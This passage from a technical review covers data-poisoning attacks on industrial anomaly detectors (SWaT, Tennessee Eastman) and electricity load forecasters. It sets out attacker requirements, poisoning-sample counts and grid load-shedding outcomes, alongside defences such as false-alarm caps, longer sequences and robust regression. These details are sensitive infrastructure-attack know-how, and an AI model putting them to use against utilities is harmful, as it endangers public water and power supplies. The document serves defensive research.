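The mean stops moving when the bracket is zero, at m = vr/(1 − v). For v = 0.2 that is 0.25r, and for v = 0.5 it is r. For v = 1 no honest data pulls the mean back, so there is no limit and the earlier result, kr/n, applies.

Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit, v/(1 − v) measured in radii, and also give the speed of approach. After i points the mean has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i of the distance. With n = 1,000 and v = 0.2, the mean gets 95 percent of the way in about 3,700 points, some 750 of them false, and the attacker gains almost nothing by continuing for years after that. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, which only slowed the attacker, because a small enough v keeps the attacker from ever reaching the target.

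The formula also implies that an attacker who wants to shift the mean by D radii needs a share of traffic, v, of at least D/(1 + D). Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and 20 classes of known attack. They set r so that 0.1 percent of honest requests fell outside that radius. The attacks lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge, so the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. They then simulated the poisoning for one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent, and found that the poisoning failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

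The agreement is impressive, but these attacks were all close to the boundary. An attacker would need substantial resources to generate 15 percent of a busy site's traffic, whereas one sensor in seven might supply about that share of the readings that train a small plant's detector. Robust averages across many sources can reduce the effect of poisoned readings, provided they remain a minority.

The attacker's share of the data has remained a central quantity in later theory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an adversary who can corrupt up to a fraction η of the training set and who knows, when choosing the corruption, the one case he wants the model to get wrong. This setting is harder for the defender than a stream to which the attacker can only add points.

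### What happens once honest points are rejected

As the attacker shifts the mean, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector raises false alarms on these points and excludes them from training, so legitimate data does less to pull the mean back. The attacker can then push the mean past the limit vr/(1 − v).

How over-optimistic this is depends on how the honest data are distributed. The table below assumes a single quantity that follows a bell curve, with r set so that 0.1 percent of honest readings fall outside r at the start.

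| False share v | Limit if all honest points are accepted | Limit if distant honest points are rejected | False alarms at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11r | 0.11r | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25r | 0.26r | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.43r | 0.48r | 4% |
| 0.5 | r | none | nearly all honest readings |
| 1 | none | none | nearly all honest readings |

The simple formula holds well until poisoned data makes up about a fifth of the total. Above a tipping point of about 34 percent, the mean moves completely away from the honest data. By the simple formula, a shift of 5r would require 83 percent of the data to be poisoned. If honest readings were spread evenly out to the edge instead of concentrated in the middle, the tipping point would be 20 percent.

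An attack that goes this far isn't quiet. When nearly every honest reading sets off an alarm, somebody will look. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a defence. The operator sets a cap on the false-alarm rate, and if the detector exceeds it, a program restores an earlier, safe model and stops the updates. For a cap α they prove that the mean can move by at most

r · (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

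on average. With v = 0.2 and α = 0.005 that is 0.256r, hardly more than 0.25r. They chose 0.5 percent for their web traffic because it rarely interrupted normal running. In the table, the same cap would stop the attack at v = 0.2 but let the one at v = 0.1 continue, and that one moves the mean by only a ninth of the radius.

One proposal is to hold back each batch of new data, for 24 hours say, and train on it only if the false-alarm rate looks normal. A web server receives plenty of requests in that time, but a pump that reports once an hour yields only 24 readings, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.7 percent. At one reading an hour, 0.7 percent is about one false alarm every six days, which operators in a busy control room could easily blame on a worn instrument. Enforcing a cap on the false-alarm rate also requires somebody to establish that the alarms were false.

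### How the assumptions hold up

The derivations follow one quantity along a line, but the two formulas for a mean hold in any number of dimensions because only movement towards the attacker's target counts. With more dimensions, however, the attacker may not be able to produce the ideal point. Kloft and Laskov had to build web requests that came close to it, and in their test against the rule that drops the most similar point, the mean moved about half as fast as the 1/n formula predicts. The attacks still worked after replacing at most 35 percent of the 250 training points. In a plant, the false value also has to agree with flow and pressure readings from other sensors, so an attacker who controls only one sensor may be unable to shift the mean in some directions.

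Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the mean and the radius exactly, because someone who can listen to the same traffic can train nearly the same model. An eavesdropper on a plant network could do this, but an outsider could not. An attacker who cautiously places his points at half the radius moves the mean half as fast and reaches half the limit. If he overestimates the radius, the detector rejects his points and raises alarms. Uncertainty therefore makes the attack harder, but not exponentially harder. In a later thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava tries to estimate how many poison samples an attack would need when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

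The last assumption, that honest data do not shift, is the least realistic for a utility. Suppose the honest mean rises by 0.2r in every n readings. An unpoisoned detector's mean lags 0.2r behind because it includes older data. If one reading in five is false and pushes the detector's mean in the same direction, the push exactly cancels the lag. The poisoned detector's mean then matches the honest mean, and the detector raises fewer false alarms than a clean one would. The extra false alarms begin only after the honest rise stops, as the false readings carry the detector's mean to 0.25r beyond the honest mean.

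## A water-treatment plant: detectors retrained on sensor data

The formulas for a poisoned mean apply to detectors simple enough to analyse on paper. A detector in an industrial plant may follow dozens of sensors at once, and many recent detectors are neural networks, for which those formulas don't hold. Researchers have had to test how these networks respond to poisoning, and the main experiments use data from one small plant in Singapore.

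The plant is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies water in six stages. Each stage has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads the sensors and switches the pumps and valves. The public dataset contains 51 signals, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. Some attacks used a falsely low water-level reading, which was meant to keep water flowing into a tank until it overflowed.

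*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tested whether an attacker could use a detector's retraining to make it accept such a reading.

### How an autoencoder notices a false reading

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its designers put a narrow layer in the middle to stop it from just copying. For example, 20 consecutive readings from each of four sensors make 80 numbers, which the network might have to compress into 40 and expand back into 80. It can do this only by using regularities in the data, such as the rise in a tank's level while the inlet valve is open. If it has learned only from normal data, it reproduces normal readings well but makes larger errors on readings that break these regularities.

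The study scaled each signal so that its normal range ran from −0.5 to 0.5. The residual at time k is the largest gap, over all the signals, between a reading x and its reconstruction x̂:

r_k = max |x̂_k − x_k|

The detector raises an alarm if even the smallest residual in a short window exceeds the detection threshold τ:

min(r_(t−W), …, r_t) > τ

With τ = 0.2, residuals of 0.26, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.28 trigger an alarm, but they would not if the third were 0.17. This rule keeps brief spikes from triggering alarms. The threshold is fairly loose, though, since it equals a fifth of a signal's normal range. If a tank's level normally varies by a metre, a reading could be off by 20 centimetres without an alarm.

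These detectors need retraining as much as load forecasters do. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues that used two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The plant had drifted so far between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data, and retraining solved the problem.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker in the study controls one sensor and wants the detector to accept a particular false reading that it would currently reject. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so each false reading used to gradually shift the detector must also pass. The retrained detector must still accept ordinary data, since false alarms would draw attention.

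The detector examines overlapping sequences of readings, so each false value appears in many of them and has to agree with the values before and after it. The attacker therefore has to falsify at least one whole cycle of the tank filling and emptying. The study calls each falsified stretch a poisoning sample.

The PLC receives the same false values as the detector, so the poisoned data also affects the pumps. Several earlier evasion studies assume the attacker can send one set of values to the PLC and another to the detector, which makes the attack much easier. Kravchik and colleagues consider their assumption more realistic for a plant with widely spread sensors and a PLC in a guarded building. They add that spare sensors protect against faults but not against an attacker, who can probably reach them too. This argument is convincing for two level gauges on the same tank, but less so for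 a flow meter a kilometre upstream.

The attacker is very strong in one respect, because he knows the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. The researchers defend this assumption by pointing out that states often sponsor attacks on industrial plants.

### Seven attacks on tank levels

The researchers chose seven SWaT attacks that falsify the level reading of a tank. The dataset doesn't record the true levels during those attacks, so the researchers simulated each one by falsifying normal training data in the same way. The detector modelled three or four signals at a time, such as a tank's level, its inflow and the state of a pump.

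They tried two ways of choosing the poisoning samples. One moves in a straight line from normal readings towards the target, and the other uses the network's gradients, which show how a change in the data would alter the trained model. Each ran for at most 300 iterations. The table gives the average number of poisoning samples needed, with the straight-line method before the slash, the gradient method after it, and a dash for failure.

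| SWaT attack and threshold | Sequence length 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: reading rises 1 mm a second (0.1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 7: reading jumps up (0.2) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16: reading falls 1 mm a second (0.1) | 3 / 1 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| 31: reading jumps down (0.1) | 11 / – | 31 / – | 29 / – | 39 / – |
| 32: reading jumps up (0.2) | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
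| 33: reading jumps up (0.2) | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / – |
| 36: reading jumps down (0.2) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

At least one method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, all except attack 16 at the three longer sequence lengths. The gradient method also failed on attack 31 at every length.

Attacks 3 and 16 change the reading gradually. At the default threshold of 0.2, they needed only one or two poisoning samples at any sequence length, because their residuals were low even before poisoning. The researchers therefore repeated both attacks at 0.1, the threshold used in the table.

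The simulation retrained the detector after every sample. If a real plant retrained weekly and the attacker could take only one step between retrainings, attack 31 would take 39 weeks at a sequence length of 30, slightly less than the intruders' stay at the Massachusetts utility. At a sequence length of 2, six of the seven attacks would take a single week, too fast to really count as slow poisoning.

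The researchers also poisoned detectors for artificial signals, which were sine waves with some noise. A false rise at the wave's lowest point, which stays mostly within the normal range, could reach 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the method and sequence length. At the highest point, where any rise leaves the normal range, the limit was 0.3 to 0.5. Part of the reason is that the network's last layer can only output values between −1 and 1, so retraining cannot make it reproduce a reading outside those bounds. Given unlimited time, the poison could make the detector accept any attack within them, but the researchers expect the plant's own drift to gradually undo the effect of a very long poisoning campaign.

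The study concludes that the detectors are somewhat robust because most attacks needed long poisoning sequences, often longer than the original training data. This conclusion fits the sine-wave tests better than the SWaT attacks. For the sine waves, the training data was as long as ten poisoning samples, and many tests needed several times that number. Of the 25 successful SWaT combinations, 11 needed three samples or fewer.

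### The earlier, more reassuring paper

A year earlier, in "Can't Boil This Frog", Kravchik and Shabtai had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same kind of detector and the same plant. They tried ten recorded SWaT attacks, including all seven from the later study, and couldn't poison the detector into accepting any of them at full size.

Most of the recorded attacks were extreme. On a scale where 1.0 was the highest level seen in training, one attack set a tank's reading to 1.814. The researchers then reduced the false readings to test milder attacks, and four worked. One of the four needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold of 0.2, and when the threshold was 0.1, neither poisoning method worked for it. For the other three, adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning completely.

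Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons for this robustness. Physical laws tie the signals together, so a false water-level reading has to be consistent with the flow and pump signals. Their networks were also small, with few parameters that an attacker could shift without spoiling the output on normal data.

The number of sensors does not explain why the later study succeeded. For attacks 33 and 36, both papers tested a detector that modelled the same four signals, with a sequence length of 2 and a threshold of 0.2. The detector resisted even the reduced attacks in the 2020 paper, but one or two samples were enough for the poisoning to succeed in the 2021 paper.

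The most important difference is probably in the attack data. The 2020 paper used readings recorded during the real attacks, in which pumps and valves had already responded to the false level. For the 2021 simulation, the researchers altered one sensor's readings in a recording of normal operation and apparently left the other signals unchanged. They had good reason to simulate attacks, because their attempts to reconstruct the missing true levels had been too imprecise, but the simulated attacks are simpler than real ones. The papers also measure attack size differently, so their figures don't show how much smaller the successful attacks were.

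In the 2020 paper, the number of poisoning samples rose almost in proportion to the amount of training data. This agrees well with the theory of the poisoned mean, in which the same happens when the mean forgets old data.

### When the plant reacts

The simulated SWaT attacks do not model how the plant would respond. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends the 2021 study by poisoning a detector in a running simulation. The simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant that control engineers use as a benchmark. It has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable controls and, in the version used, 20 automatic controllers that act to keep the process steady.

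Each of four attacks was designed to falsify one sensor's readings and cause trouble elsewhere in the plant that would force a shutdown. In one, a falsely high flow reading led a controller to close a valve. When the true reading returned, the valve opened and liquid flooded the next vessel.

Poisoning was harder here for two reasons. The controllers reacted to each poisoning sample, which made other signals jump and set off the alarm. The samples also disturbed the plant. In one of the attacks, smaller false readings were enough to cause a shutdown after earlier poisoning, so an attacker could stop the plant by accident before the detector had been poisoned enough to miss the attack. The researchers had to train two more models for each attack, one to predict the plant's reaction and one to predict a shutdown.

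With this help, all four attacks worked. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alarms during the attacks. After 4 to 11 poisoning samples, it raised none during three of them and a few during the fourth, just before the shutdown and too late for anyone to act. On fixed recordings of signals from the same process, the straight-line method had nearly always needed just one sample at similar sequence lengths. The attacks on the recordings differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but the researchers conclude that tests on fixed data don't show how poisoning will work in a plant that reacts.

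The shutdown models relied on 518 to 19,537 simulated test cases per attack. Nobody could run that many trials on a working plant unnoticed, so a real attacker would need an accurate simulator of that plant. The gradient method was too erratic for the researchers to use in the simulator. They didn't run the tests on a physical plant because thousands of trials would have been expensive and some could have caused overheating or dangerous pressure.

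The 2022 evaluation also covered BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water-distribution network, and WADI, a dataset from a scaled-down physical one. The straight-line method needed one to three samples at sequence lengths of up to 20. At a length of 30, it needed eight for BATADAL and failed for WADI.

### A lower threshold, longer sequences and a second detector

The simplest of the three defences tested in the 2021 study was lowering the threshold. Attack 7 needed more poisoning samples as the threshold fell, and poisoning became impossible below a value that depended on the sequence length. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower the threshold from the default of 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. Some of the attacks therefore succeeded more because of the loose threshold than because of any weakness in autoencoders. But the SWaT data contain only a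 week of normal operation, and a threshold that causes no false alarms in that week might cause many over a year, as pumps wear and the weather changes.

The next defence is to use longer sequences. In the table above, raising the length from 2 to 30 increased the number of samples needed for attack 7 from 1 to at least 11, and made attack 16 impossible. Normal detection became only slightly worse, as measured by F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, where 1 is perfect. F1 fell from 0.846 at a length of 1 to 0.824 at 40, and hardly changed between 10 and 30. The number of samples needed didn't always rise with length, since attack 36 needed slightly fewer at 30 than at 20 with the straight-line method.

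The remaining defence runs two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and either can raise the alarm. The poison then has to satisfy both. The researchers tested this only on sine waves and only with the straight-line method:

| Detector | Samples needed, attack size 0.4 | Samples needed, attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sequence length 22 | 3 | 5 |
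| Both together | 12 | 62 |

Sixty-two samples are more than six times the original training data, and adding them at one a week would take more than a year. The poisoning still succeeded, however, and two detectors will usually raise more false alarms than one. The detector with a sequence length of 22 took fewer samples to poison than the one with a length of 2, so longer sequences alone gave no protection in this test.

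Secrecy about the detector also helps, though the researchers didn't list it as a defence. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for one detector and applied it to others, again using artificial signals. Their table shows 16 successes against the original detector. Of these, 13 also worked against a detector with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training), and 9 worked against a detector with a third optimizer. Their text gives lower rates, 40 and 28 percent, apparently because it counts each combination twice.

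A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals, was much harder to poison than an autoencoder without access to the model. The researchers tried 70 combinations of settings, and the poison lowered the network's residuals by a similar amount, but never enough to hide the attack. A utility could therefore gain something by pairing detectors of different types instead of two autoencoders, but an attacker who had stolen both models could presumably design poison for the pair.

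Poison designed for detectors with short sequences usually worked on those with longer sequences, but not the other way around. In these tests, the researchers added all the poison to the training data at once, without checking whether the other detector would have accepted each sample. In practice, the detector would probably have rejected some of them.

### Attack records in the training archive

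An intruder who can write to the plant's archive can put false readings into the training data without getting each one past the detector. The same damage can happen by mistake, for example if someone labels the hours of an attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, studied this case on SWaT data with 11 kinds of detector. They trained each detector once, after contaminating the normal training data by an amount equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of its size. They either added randomly chosen attack readings, added the attack readings closest to the normal average, or put random noise into some of the normal readings.

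| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences (LSTM) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that performed best on clean data were mostly the ones whose performance fell most when attack readings entered the training data. With just 1 percent of random attack readings, the sequence autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The local outlier factor scores a reading by how closely its neighbours in the training data surround it, so a few stored attack readings can make later attacks look ordinary. PCA and the support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data) summarize the whole dataset, and a small share of bad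 readings affects them less.

PCA did better here than in the Antidote experiments, possibly because the data were poisoned differently. Rubinstein and colleagues designed their chaff traffic to hide one planned denial-of-service flood, whereas Ozbek and colleagues used ordinary attack records and did not search for the most damaging poison. Ozbek and colleagues also set every detector's threshold on clean data with the attacks already labelled, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have.

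The more robust detectors also missed more of the attacks, even with clean training data. PCA missed 31 percent of the attack readings and the isolation forest missed 42 percent. The sequence autoencoder missed 20 percent, but the researchers scored it on overlapping sequences instead of single readings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Random noise had little effect on any of the detectors. However, each altered reading received its own random error, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over thousands of readings. An ageing level sensor's errors are all in the same direction, and Ozbek and colleagues caution that their result does not extend to such biased or persistent corruption.

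## Electricity load forecasting: false weather inputs and false load histories

A utility can check its load forecast against meter readings within a day, so poisoned forecasts should be easier to notice than poisoned detectors, as long as the readings are accurate.

Evasion and poisoning experiments on load forecasters are easy to confuse because both can involve false temperatures or loads. An operator can recover from evasion by discarding the false input and rerunning the model, but after poisoning the utility has to retrain the model on a clean history, which it may no longer have.

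### False temperatures and a finished model

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, tested how much damage an attacker could do by falsifying the temperatures that a forecaster gets from an outside weather service. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time, on hourly Swiss loads and weather data for Zurich, Basel and other cities from January 2015 to May 2017. On clean test data, the day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 1.58 percent. The researchers then altered the temperatures fed to the model, each by no more than a fixed number of degrees, without changing the model itself.

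In the worst hours, changes of up to 1°F (0.6°C) moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts, and changes of up to 5°F (2.8°C) produced errors of more than 1,200 megawatts. Swiss load normally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so these shifts were about 5 to 8 percent and 13 to 18 percent of load. A change of 0.6°C is unlikely to alter real Swiss demand by 500 megawatts. Much of the effect probably comes from the forecasting network itself, which reacts strongly to combinations of hourly temperatures that rarely occur in nature.

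Weather forecasts can be wrong by a degree without any tampering, so a limit on the size of the error won't catch an attack that alters the forecast by that much. But the attacker picks errors that all push the load forecast in the same direction. Comparing forecasts from two independent weather services would be a better check.

The main tests used black-box attacks, in which the attacker could only query the model. Chen and colleagues consider such attacks possible where a company sells forecasting as a service. An attacker who knew all the parameters did about equally well, so keeping them secret does little to protect a model that outsiders can query freely.

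In this setup, the model learns from recorded temperatures and uses forecast temperatures only in operation, so a false weather forecast would not poison the next version of the model unless the attacker also changed the recorded temperatures.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Chen and colleagues also ran the false forecasts through simulated grids. A day ahead, one program chooses which power stations to start, picking the cheapest set that can meet the forecast plus a 3 percent reserve without overloading any line. On the day, a second program divides the actual load among the stations already running and cuts off some customers if those stations can't cover it.

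Suppose demand tomorrow will be 8,000 megawatts and the operator adds a 3 percent reserve to the forecast. If the forecast is 1.58 percent too low, at 7,874 megawatts, the operator has 8,110 megawatts running, which is enough. If false temperatures lower an otherwise accurate forecast by 500 megawatts, to 7,500, the operator has only 7,725 megawatts running and is 275 short. Power stations come in fixed sizes, so the operator often has slightly more capacity running than this. If false temperatures raise the forecast by 500 megawatts, the operator pays to start stations that customers don't need, and minimum running times can keep those stations on for hours.

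A grid can also fail even when enough capacity is running. On some of the simulated days, the stations couldn't raise their output quickly enough, or the power they produced overloaded a power line.

The main results come from a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. With clean forecasts, the grid shed no load on any of 122 test days. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could falsify temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of them. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who picked buses at random also caused shedding, but needed to falsify more of them. The shortages arose because stations were switched off, since the grid's total capacity was over 1.5 times the yearly peak.

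Chen and colleagues reported results for a single day on a larger grid with 118 buses. False forecasts at five or ten buses led the program to leave several stations off, causing overloaded lines and some load shedding.

These counts probably overstate the danger to a real grid. In the simulation, nobody revises the plan between the day-ahead forecast and the actual hour. ERCOT's tools issue new forecasts every hour, and an operator who sees demand running above the forecast can start fast gas turbines or buy power from a neighbouring grid. The counts also give a day with a small, brief cut the same weight as a day with a large one. The attack was designed to maximize the combined cost of generation and shed load, so raising generation costs counted toward its objective even on days without a cut.

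### False meter readings and a repair that needs true ones

An attacker can also falsify the recent loads that a forecaster uses as inputs. In *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions Through Dynamic Data*, Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) simulated a local network with 109 homes and businesses. Their forecaster used the temperatures and the last 24 hours of every customer's meter readings. The attacker knew both the forecaster and the anomaly detector guarding it, and could change a reading by up to 20 percent.

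The researchers' defence was an autoencoder that repeatedly hid a random part of the readings, reconstructed the data from the rest and replaced readings that didn't fit. It ran at three levels of sensitivity. After a badly wrong forecast, the program gave more weight to the level that had come closest to the measured load. The mean squared error was 0.126 with clean data. The table shows the error under attack when the autoencoder hid 5 percent of the readings in each of 80 rounds.

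| Share of meters falsified | Error without repair | Error with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.500 |

The repair helped a great deal here, but it was sensitive to its settings. When it hid 20 percent of the readings over 40 rounds, the error with 40 percent of meters falsified was 0.994, worse than with no repair. It also needs an accurate figure for the actual load, which it uses to select a sensitivity level. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulation platform on which others can run this kind of test.

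### Planned poison in the training data

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, changed the training data, whereas the Swiss and smart-meter tests left the model itself sound. Their data, from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012, contained hourly loads and temperatures for 20 zones. Their main targets were multiple linear regression, which predicts load as a weighted sum of inputs, and neural networks. According to Agah and colleagues, falsifying loads, temperatures or both corrupted the forecasts even though an outlier detector was checking the data.

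Linear regression makes it cheap to work out the effect of a false record. For ordinary least squares, the coefficients are

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs and y the loads. If somebody changes the loads by Δ, the coefficients change by (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΔ, and nobody has to retrain anything to find that out. Liang and colleagues derived a formula of this kind for a round of poisoning and searched for the most damaging changes. They then used the result to help construct poison for other models, such as neural networks. A utility could use the same arithmetic in its own defence, to find the records with the most influence on its forecast for, say, a very hot afternoon, and check those first.

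An outlier detector judges a reading by comparing it with similar readings, so it can miss a false reading if an attacker has changed the similar ones as well. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) gave much the same warning about coordinated attacks in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*.

### How much corruption a load history can bear

*Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) used the same competition data but multiplied loads by random factors, unlike Liang and colleagues, who planned their false values. It compared four models on forecasts a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and counts larger ones by their absolute size, was the most robust. Linear regression was a close second, followed by a neural network and then fuzzy interaction regression,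 whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption was large.

*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, tests three regressions designed for bad data. One, L1 regression, minimizes the sum of absolute errors, whereas ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. The other two fit the data, reduce the weight of readings far from the fit, and fit again.

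In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared some of these methods with a new one. They trained the models on hourly data from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on true loads from 2007, using actual temperatures. The new method first runs an L1 regression. It then gives each reading a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower the further the size of the reading's residual is from the typical size. Finally, it fits a curved surface to the weighted data.

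The next table shows average forecast errors in percent. The false loads were on average 50 percent too high, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

| Share of loads falsified | Ordinary regression | Reweighted regression | L1 regression | Support vector regression | New weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22 | 5.30 | 5.33 | 6.31 | 5.38 |
| 40% | 17.41 | 5.23 | 5.19 | 6.91 | 5.27 |
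| 50% | 22.66 | 10.44 | 5.97 | 8.87 | 5.60 |
| 60% | 27.36 | 21.93 | 10.35 | 12.93 | 5.81 |
| 70% | 32.52 | 29.19 | 20.56 | 19.77 | 9.58 |
| 90% | 41.98 | 40.97 | 39.62 | 37.25 | 32.14 |

Robust regression loses almost no accuracy on clean data, and its error stays near 5 percent when 40 percent of the load history is falsified. Support vector regression is less accurate even before any data is falsified, which Luo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The new method still works when 60 percent of the data is false, because the true loads agree with one another while the false ones are scattered.

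When the false loads agree with one another too, the advantage disappears. Luo and colleagues kept 70 percent of the loads false, and on average 50 percent too high, but varied the scatter:

| Standard deviation of the change | Ordinary regression | L1 regression | New weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 32.43 | 31.77 | 28.25 |
| 50 points | 32.52 | 20.56 | 9.58 |
| 100 points | 31.40 | 9.53 | 6.70 |
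| 150 points | 32.30 | 6.82 | 6.59 |

Changing recorded loads by similar amounts does far more harm than changing them by widely varying amounts with the same average. With the widest scatter, many of the changes lower the load instead of raising it, so they partly cancel the increases. About one altered load in six would be negative, which the simplest range check would find.

The reweighted regression had a similar weakness. When the researchers lowered 40 percent of loads by exactly 50 percent, its error was 20.37 percent, barely below ordinary regression's 20.93 percent. The error was 8.05 percent for L1 regression and 6.22 percent for the new method. On separate data from New England, with 70 percent of loads lowered by 30 percent on average, the new method's error for the whole region was 4.86 percent, compared with 9.41 percent for L1 regression.

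These attacks are strange, though, because anyone could see without statistics that half of a load history jumps by 50 percent from one hour to the next. An attacker who could rewrite most of an archive would surely make smoother changes. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* reports a similar pattern for wind farms. A support vector machine held up best among the tested models that predict a single value, and none of the six models tested was accurate under very strong attacks.

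### Why absolute errors resist outliers but not a small bias

The reason is easiest to see with a model that predicts one constant, c. The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − c)², and the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors, Σ|yᵢ − c|. A reading's pull on c grows in proportion to its distance from c with squared errors, but is the same at any distance with absolute errors.

Five loads of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 megawatts have a mean and median of 100. If an attacker changes the 102 to 202, the mean rises to 120 but the median stays at 100. If the attacker instead adds 2 megawatts to every load, both rise to 102.

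The median does move a little when several readings are false. If a share v of them lies far above all the true ones, the median settles at the point with a fraction

0.5 / (1 − v)

of the true readings below it. For v = 0.05 that is 53 percent, and for v = 0.4 it is 83 percent. If true loads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the median shifts by 0.3 percent in the first case and 4.8 percent in the second. The size of the false readings makes no difference. Once they make up more than half, however, the median is one of them.

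When a fraction of the loads is changed, the mean shifts by that fraction times the average size of the change, without limit. Luo and colleagues tested an average increase of 200 percent in 5 percent of loads, which should shift the mean by 10 percent. Ordinary regression's error was 9.96 percent, while L1 regression's stayed at 5.27 percent.

Suppose an attacker multiplies every load by 1 + b. If θ minimized Σ|yᵢ − xᵢθ| for the original loads, then (1 + b)θ minimizes Σ|(1 + b)yᵢ − xᵢθ| for the scaled ones. Every forecast rises by the fraction b, and every residual stays the same as a percentage of the load. The same is true with squared errors. Robust methods don't help, because scaling the whole history equally creates no outliers.

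In their nearest test, Luo and colleagues altered every load by a random percentage with a small positive average. At an average of 15 percent, the forecast error was 12.80 percent for ordinary regression, 12.63 for L1 regression and 11.31 for the new method. At an average of 2.5 percent, ordinary regression's error fell from 5.22 percent with the true history to 5.09 with the false one, so a utility that compared the two histories by forecast accuracy would have chosen the false one. The error probably fell because the model trained on the true history had forecast slightly too low for 2007.

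Luo and colleagues list a slowly growing bias among the attacks that still needed study. Their regression gives some idea of its effect, because the model captures steady growth in demand with a trend term, a coefficient multiplied by time. A false increase of 1 megawatt a week would add 1 megawatt a week to that coefficient and leave all the residuals unchanged, whether the model is fitted with squared or absolute errors. After two years, the history would be 104 megawatts too high. The forecast for the end of the third year would be 156 megawatts too high, even if the attacker stopped when training ended.

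### A meter that drifts

Luo and colleagues scored their poisoned models against true loads. A utility with a false meter has to score its forecasts against that meter.

Suppose the true load stays at 1,000 megawatts, but the meter reads 1 megawatt more each week, so that it reads 1,001 in week 1 and 1,052 in week 52. The utility forecasts each week's load as the mean of the last eight readings. Its forecast for week 52 is the mean of the readings from weeks 44 to 51, which is 1,047.5 megawatts. This is 47.5 megawatts above the true load, but the utility would think it was 4.5 megawatts too low because the meter reads 1,052.

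The apparent error has been 4.5 megawatts since week 8 and will stay there as long as the drift continues, while the real error grows by a megawatt a week. The apparent error is under half a percent, so it would never set off the CUSUM described earlier, which has an allowance of 1 percent. It also has the wrong sign, because the forecasts look slightly low when they are really too high. An analyst who noticed that they always looked low would add 4.5 megawatts and make them worse.

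Comparing different models on their past accuracy does not help either:

| Forecast for week 52 | Value (MW) | Apparent error (MW) | Real error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the original load | 1,000 | 52 | 0 |
| Mean of the last 26 readings | 1,038.5 | 13.5 | 38.5 |
| Mean of the last 8 readings | 1,047.5 | 4.5 | 47.5 |
| Last reading | 1,051 | 1 | 51 |

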